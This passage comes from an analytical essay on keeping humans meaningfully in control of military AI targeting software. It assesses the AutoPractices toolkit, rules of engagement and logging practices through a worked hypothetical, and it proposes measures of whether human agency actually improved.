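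Public opinion therefore gives some support to a rule against weapons that kill without human involvement, and much less to a rule on how carefully a person must review what software proposes. The survey could not test the second point because it told respondents only whether a human was involved, not how carefully that person reviewed the software's proposals. Respondents who accepted a "human in the loop" probably imagined somebody who thinks about the decision, and opinion might change if the question mentioned that the human had 20 seconds. They also answered a month before the Iran war began, when few could have known of a case like Minab.

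## How practices can be changed to strengthen human agency

Designers, buyers, instructors and commanders decide what an intelligence officer's screen should show and how long the officer should look at a house before approving a strike. A treaty is unlikely to specify such details, but the people who decide them could change them. If their practices have made a smaller human role acceptable, as Bode argues, better practices might make a larger one acceptable. The University of Southern Denmark describes this idea as the starting point of the AutoPractices project, whose toolkit of January 2026 is the fullest attempt to apply it.

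### How 49 specialists made the toolkit

The AutoPractices team began in June 2024 by reviewing earlier research, from which it took its definition of human agency and its model of the lifecycle. Between October 2024 and March 2025 it sent specialists an online survey with eight open questions. Among other things, it asked them to name three activities that help people exercise agency when they work with AI and three that harm it. The team also interviewed some participants and sorted all the answers into eight themes, which became the *Map of Practices*. Participants who agreed to be named include Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran Project Maven in its early years, and Nathan Wood, who defends preset limits on weapons.

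Two workshops followed, one online in May 2025 and one in Odense, Denmark, in June. Participants discussed the draft map and worked through a scenario about a swarm of underwater drones. They had to choose, for example, between drones that send operators everything they record and drones that select what to send first. On a slow network, the full recordings may arrive late, but if the drones select what to send first, operators promptly get information that software has already filtered. The team then wrote the toolkit, sent it to the 21 workshop participants for comment and revised it.

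The AutoPractices Project lists 54 practices, most of them grouped by lifecycle stage, and marks which of the three parts of agency each one supports: understanding a system, deliberating about its output, and being able to act. For instance, recording where the training data came from supports understanding and deliberation, while a way to override the system supports deliberation and action. Of the 54 practices, 42 support understanding, 41 support deliberation and only 27 support action. None of the seven practices in the training stage supports action, although a separate entry on training across the lifecycle does. These marks are the team's own judgement, but the imbalance is a weakness because agency requires all three parts.

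The team condenses the list into four recommendations:

- Decide early what a system is for and where nobody may use it, because everyone who works on it later inherits those decisions.
- Keep users in contact with developers, testers and commanders, so that a fault reaches somebody who can correct it.
- Train everyone involved, including senior officers and politicians, and train them again when the system changes.
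- Make a concrete plan, in which an armed force takes stock of its staff and money, compares its present practices with the toolkit, chooses priorities and exchanges experience with others.

The team calls this approach "bottom-up", meaning that it starts from people's daily work instead of from a treaty. The term is slightly misleading. Eleven of the 54 practices belong to the stage before development, more than to any other stage, and these mainly concern political and strategic decision-makers. An intelligence officer who read the toolkit could change very little about the screen on their own.

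### One limit, from the ministry to the review

A hypothetical example shows how the practices depend on one another. Suppose an army wants software that proposes buildings as targets. Before development starts, defence ministry officials decide that nobody may approve a building unless the evidence includes an image from the past 48 hours, because people move in and out of buildings during a war. They record this reason for their successors. Only a brigade commander may waive the limit, and only in writing.

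The designers show the age of the newest image beside each marked house on the officer's screen, and let the officer open all the images and intercepts that led to the mark. If the newest image is more than 48 hours old, the approval button does not work. The army's buyers make this lock a condition of the contract. They also add a clause that lets users demand changes at no extra cost if "concept drift" weakens human control, as one participant suggested in Nadibaidze's map. Concept drift occurs when the world changes and the patterns a model has learned no longer hold.

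Testers then feed the system 200 old images. It blocks 180 but accepts the other 20, because somebody copied them into a new database last week and the software reads the date of the copy. The developers change the software to read the date the camera took the picture. The testers also watch officers use the screen and find several take the word "current" beside a house to mean a colleague has checked it. The designers replace the word with the image's age in hours.

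Instructors warn new officers that a recent image doesn't prove a target is valid, since the image can still show a school. In exercises, some houses are wrongly marked as targets even though their images are new. Trainees earn points for rejecting these houses and explaining why, and lose none for taking several minutes to decide.

Targeting software marks a house as a probable command post because of radio traffic and six vans parked outside. The newest image is 31 hours old, which is recent enough for the software to allow approval. An officer opens the image, sees the vans' drivers unloading crates beside market stalls, and rejects the house. The log records the software's proposal, the images she opened, the six minutes she took and her reason. Her rejection also blocks the house on her colleagues' screens until somebody adds new evidence.

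At the end of the month, a panel of officers, lawyers and developers reviews the logs. In districts with street markets, the software proposed 60 buildings, and officers rejected 18 of them because it had mistaken delivery vans for military vehicles. Elsewhere, they rejected 4 of 400 for that reason. The panel bars the software from proposing buildings in market districts until the developers have retrained it and the testers have approved the new version. If that version makes the same mistake, the army will withdraw it. The panel also reports the problem to the officials who set the original limit, so that they can account for markets when they order the next system.

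### What fails without the log

Now suppose the army drops the log to save each officer half a minute per target, and changes nothing else. The officer still rejects the house with the vans, so its occupants are as safe as before. But the 18 rejections came from 12 officers, and each remembers only one or two mistakes, too few to suggest a pattern. The panel sees that officers approved most of the proposals and keeps the software in use.

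The people at risk are those in the houses that officers approved as targets without question. If officers catch 60 per cent of mistakes of this kind, the 18 proposals they rejected were among about 30 wrong ones, and they approved the other 12 or so. They will probably approve a similar number next month. The panel's restriction would have prevented these approvals too, even where the officer noticed nothing. If the developers retrain the software on approved targets, the new data will include these mistakes as correct examples.

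A log that nobody reads would fail in the same way. The AutoPractices team warns that documentation does not reduce risk by itself, and Bode likewise says that feedback depends on the organisation being open to it. The toolkit also proposes a recorder like an airliner's black box, which could send its data to remote storage, where it would be harder for a unit to delete an embarrassing entry.

### A commission and rules of engagement

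The Netherlands launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit in The Hague. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) places the responsibility on developers and armed forces. Its main idea is that they should build legal and ethical compliance into a system, and into the organisation that uses it, from the beginning. It sets out three guiding principles, five core recommendations and guidance for each stage of the lifecycle. Unlike the toolkit, it also proposes red lines for AI in decisions about nuclear weapons.

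Several defence and foreign ministries commented on the commission's drafts, which may make governments more willing to use the result. The commission and the toolkit broadly agree, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because Bode and several other toolkit contributors also advised the commission or sat on it.

Militaries could also use rules of engagement to strengthen human agency in combat. The Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024) describes these rules as directives that turn complex laws and policies into simple instructions on when and how to use force. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using them to regulate AI. For example, a commander could forbid officers to approve a target suggested by AI software unless a second source confirms it.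 Soldiers already know they must obey such rules, and a commander can tighten them quickly.

A commander can loosen rules of engagement just as quickly, though, and often in secret. They are also written after the software is designed, too late to add a missing date to its screen. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, suggests that they may eventually have to be specific to weapons instead of operators. This would help in the example, because a rule written for that software could repeat the 48-hour limit and name the districts where officers must not use it.

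### What the toolkit leaves unproven

The toolkit records what specialists think would strengthen agency, but the project did not measure whether any of the 54 practices does so. The team chose the participants, gave them its definition of agency and asked them how to ensure it, so their answers were likely to fit its theory. The toolkit does not show how many participants favoured each practice. Nadibaidze also withholds the number from each profession, reasoning that participants might describe themselves differently. Readers therefore cannot tell how many had approved a target.

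The project's reliance on expert opinion is a reasonable place to start when little other evidence exists. Armed forces already apply many of these practices to other systems, and experienced people are often right about what will go wrong. But expert opinion is less useful for setting priorities, because an army that can adopt only five of the practices does not know which five matter most.

Many entries are also too general to constrain anyone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests a stricter standard. The study screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. It counted a practice only if the source made clear what to examine, at which stage and against what criterion. The toolkit's instruction to "test the interface" would probably fail the last condition, since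 it does not specify what result would be bad enough to stop a purchase. The AutoPractices team left such details to each armed force because they depend on the system and the conflict. But until someone sets a number like the 48 hours in the example, a supplier can claim to have followed almost any of these practices.

A deeper difficulty is that, according to the theory behind the project, a careful practice can remain a mere habit, just as a careless one can. Officers might complete every log entry but think the log is pointless, and stop as soon as a commander lets them. The team emphasises organisational culture, which suggests that it sees this problem, but it offers little advice on how to change the culture of a unit that values speed.

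It is also too early to expect much change. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, describes a plan in which participants first promote the toolkit and armed forces then gradually adjust their practices, but it names no armed force that has done so. Researchers have begun to cite the toolkit, for example in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, but citations don't show that any armed force uses it.

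### Good faith, time and money

The project assumes good faith, so nothing in the toolkit would stop a force that wanted to kill civilians from using better feedback and training to do so more efficiently. The toolkit could still help, because many wrongful attacks involve no such intention. The Patriot crew that shot down the British jet, for example, thought they were firing at a missile. Logs could also help prosecutors if the suspects do not control them. The assumption is a bigger problem when a government means to obey the law but demands more targets than its officers have time to check.

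Careful practices seem to require only modest extra staff time for planned strikes, though commanders may object that they take too long in combat. Spending ten more minutes on each of the roughly 340 targets that American forces struck per day in Iran would take about 57 hours of work a day, or six officers on ten-hour shifts. Reviewing the targets that officers reject would take more time. A large military could find the staff, but a moving target might escape during the delay.

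One participant in Nadibaidze's map suggested limiting speed except in situations that are "absolutely time critical", such as an incoming missile. The exception is sensible, since an air defence crew may have only ten seconds to respond, but it is easy to apply too broadly because a commander under pressure can call almost any target urgent. An army could require a named officer to declare each exception, and could publish the total within the force. If half of all targets were declared urgent, the limit would have little effect.

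Poorer armed forces may lack the engineers to run independent tests and the money for realistic simulators. The toolkit acknowledges this problem but treats solving it as outside its scope. HCSS's *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025) observes that the quality of militaries' internal controls varies between states, and that states harmonise these controls only as far as doing so brings a military advantage. Forces that buy a finished product also have little influence over its first two stages.

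A small army can adopt some practices at little cost, such as forbidding the software's use in towns, requiring a written reason for every rejection and training officers with printed images. Independent testing costs much more, and the AutoPractices team advises buyers not to rely solely on results from vendors or even allies. An army that cannot test software that proposes targets has a good reason not to buy it, but its government may disagree if the enemy already has something similar.

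### Could better practices make a ban less likely?

Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons might consider the toolkit harmful, because a manufacturer could advertise that it follows the toolkit and a government could cite its own logs and training courses as proof that no treaty is needed. The team's view that there is no universal solution and that details should depend on local conditions is also uncomfortably close to Russia's insistence that each state choose its own methods of control.

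The team says its practices complement international rules and do not replace legal obligations. It mentions a prohibition on weapons that target people as one limit a government might set early. It also wants testers to be able to conclude that nobody should deploy a system. Supporting the toolkit is therefore consistent with supporting a ban, but a government could still adopt the logs, ignore the prohibition and claim credit for both.

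The objection is much stronger for some systems than for others. The Geneva talks do not cover software that only proposes targets, so opposing better practices for it would not help bring about a ban. For a weapon that finds and attacks people without supervision, a ban would be more dependable than a voluntary list of good practices, which each commander could choose to ignore.

### How an armed force could tell whether agency improved

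An army could test whether the toolkit helps by giving the new screens, training and logs to a randomly chosen half of its targeting units and making the other half wait six months. If only the first half improved during that time, the changes would be the likely cause. The army would need at least one measure for each part of agency. Counting completed courses and forms would show only that staff had followed the toolkit.

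| Part of agency | What to measure | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and foreseeing | How well officers predict the kinds of building that the software will misjudge | Officers may memorise the test cases |
| Deliberating in time | How many planted mistakes officers catch in an exercise at their usual pace, and how many correct proposals they reject | Officers may be more careful in an exercise than at work |
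| Acting with effect | How often a colleague approves a rejected target without new evidence, and how many days pass between a reported fault and a repair or restriction | Officers may stop reporting faults, which would make the record look better |

The exercises would have to be fairly large. Suppose officers in the waiting units catch 16 of 40 planted mistakes, and those with the new arrangements catch 24 of 40. If the decisions are independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. If the officers instead caught 40 and 60 mistakes out of 100, the figure would fall below 1 per cent.

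Measures of acting with effect deserve particular attention because the toolkit supports that part of agency least. They are also the easiest to collect, since an army that keeps proper logs already has the data.

Even if results on all these measures improved, a norm might not have changed. To check, the army could compare the performance reports of officers who often reject proposed targets with those of officers who seldom do. The unit would still expect speed if officers who rejected many targets, usually correctly, received worse reports than colleagues who approved nearly everything.
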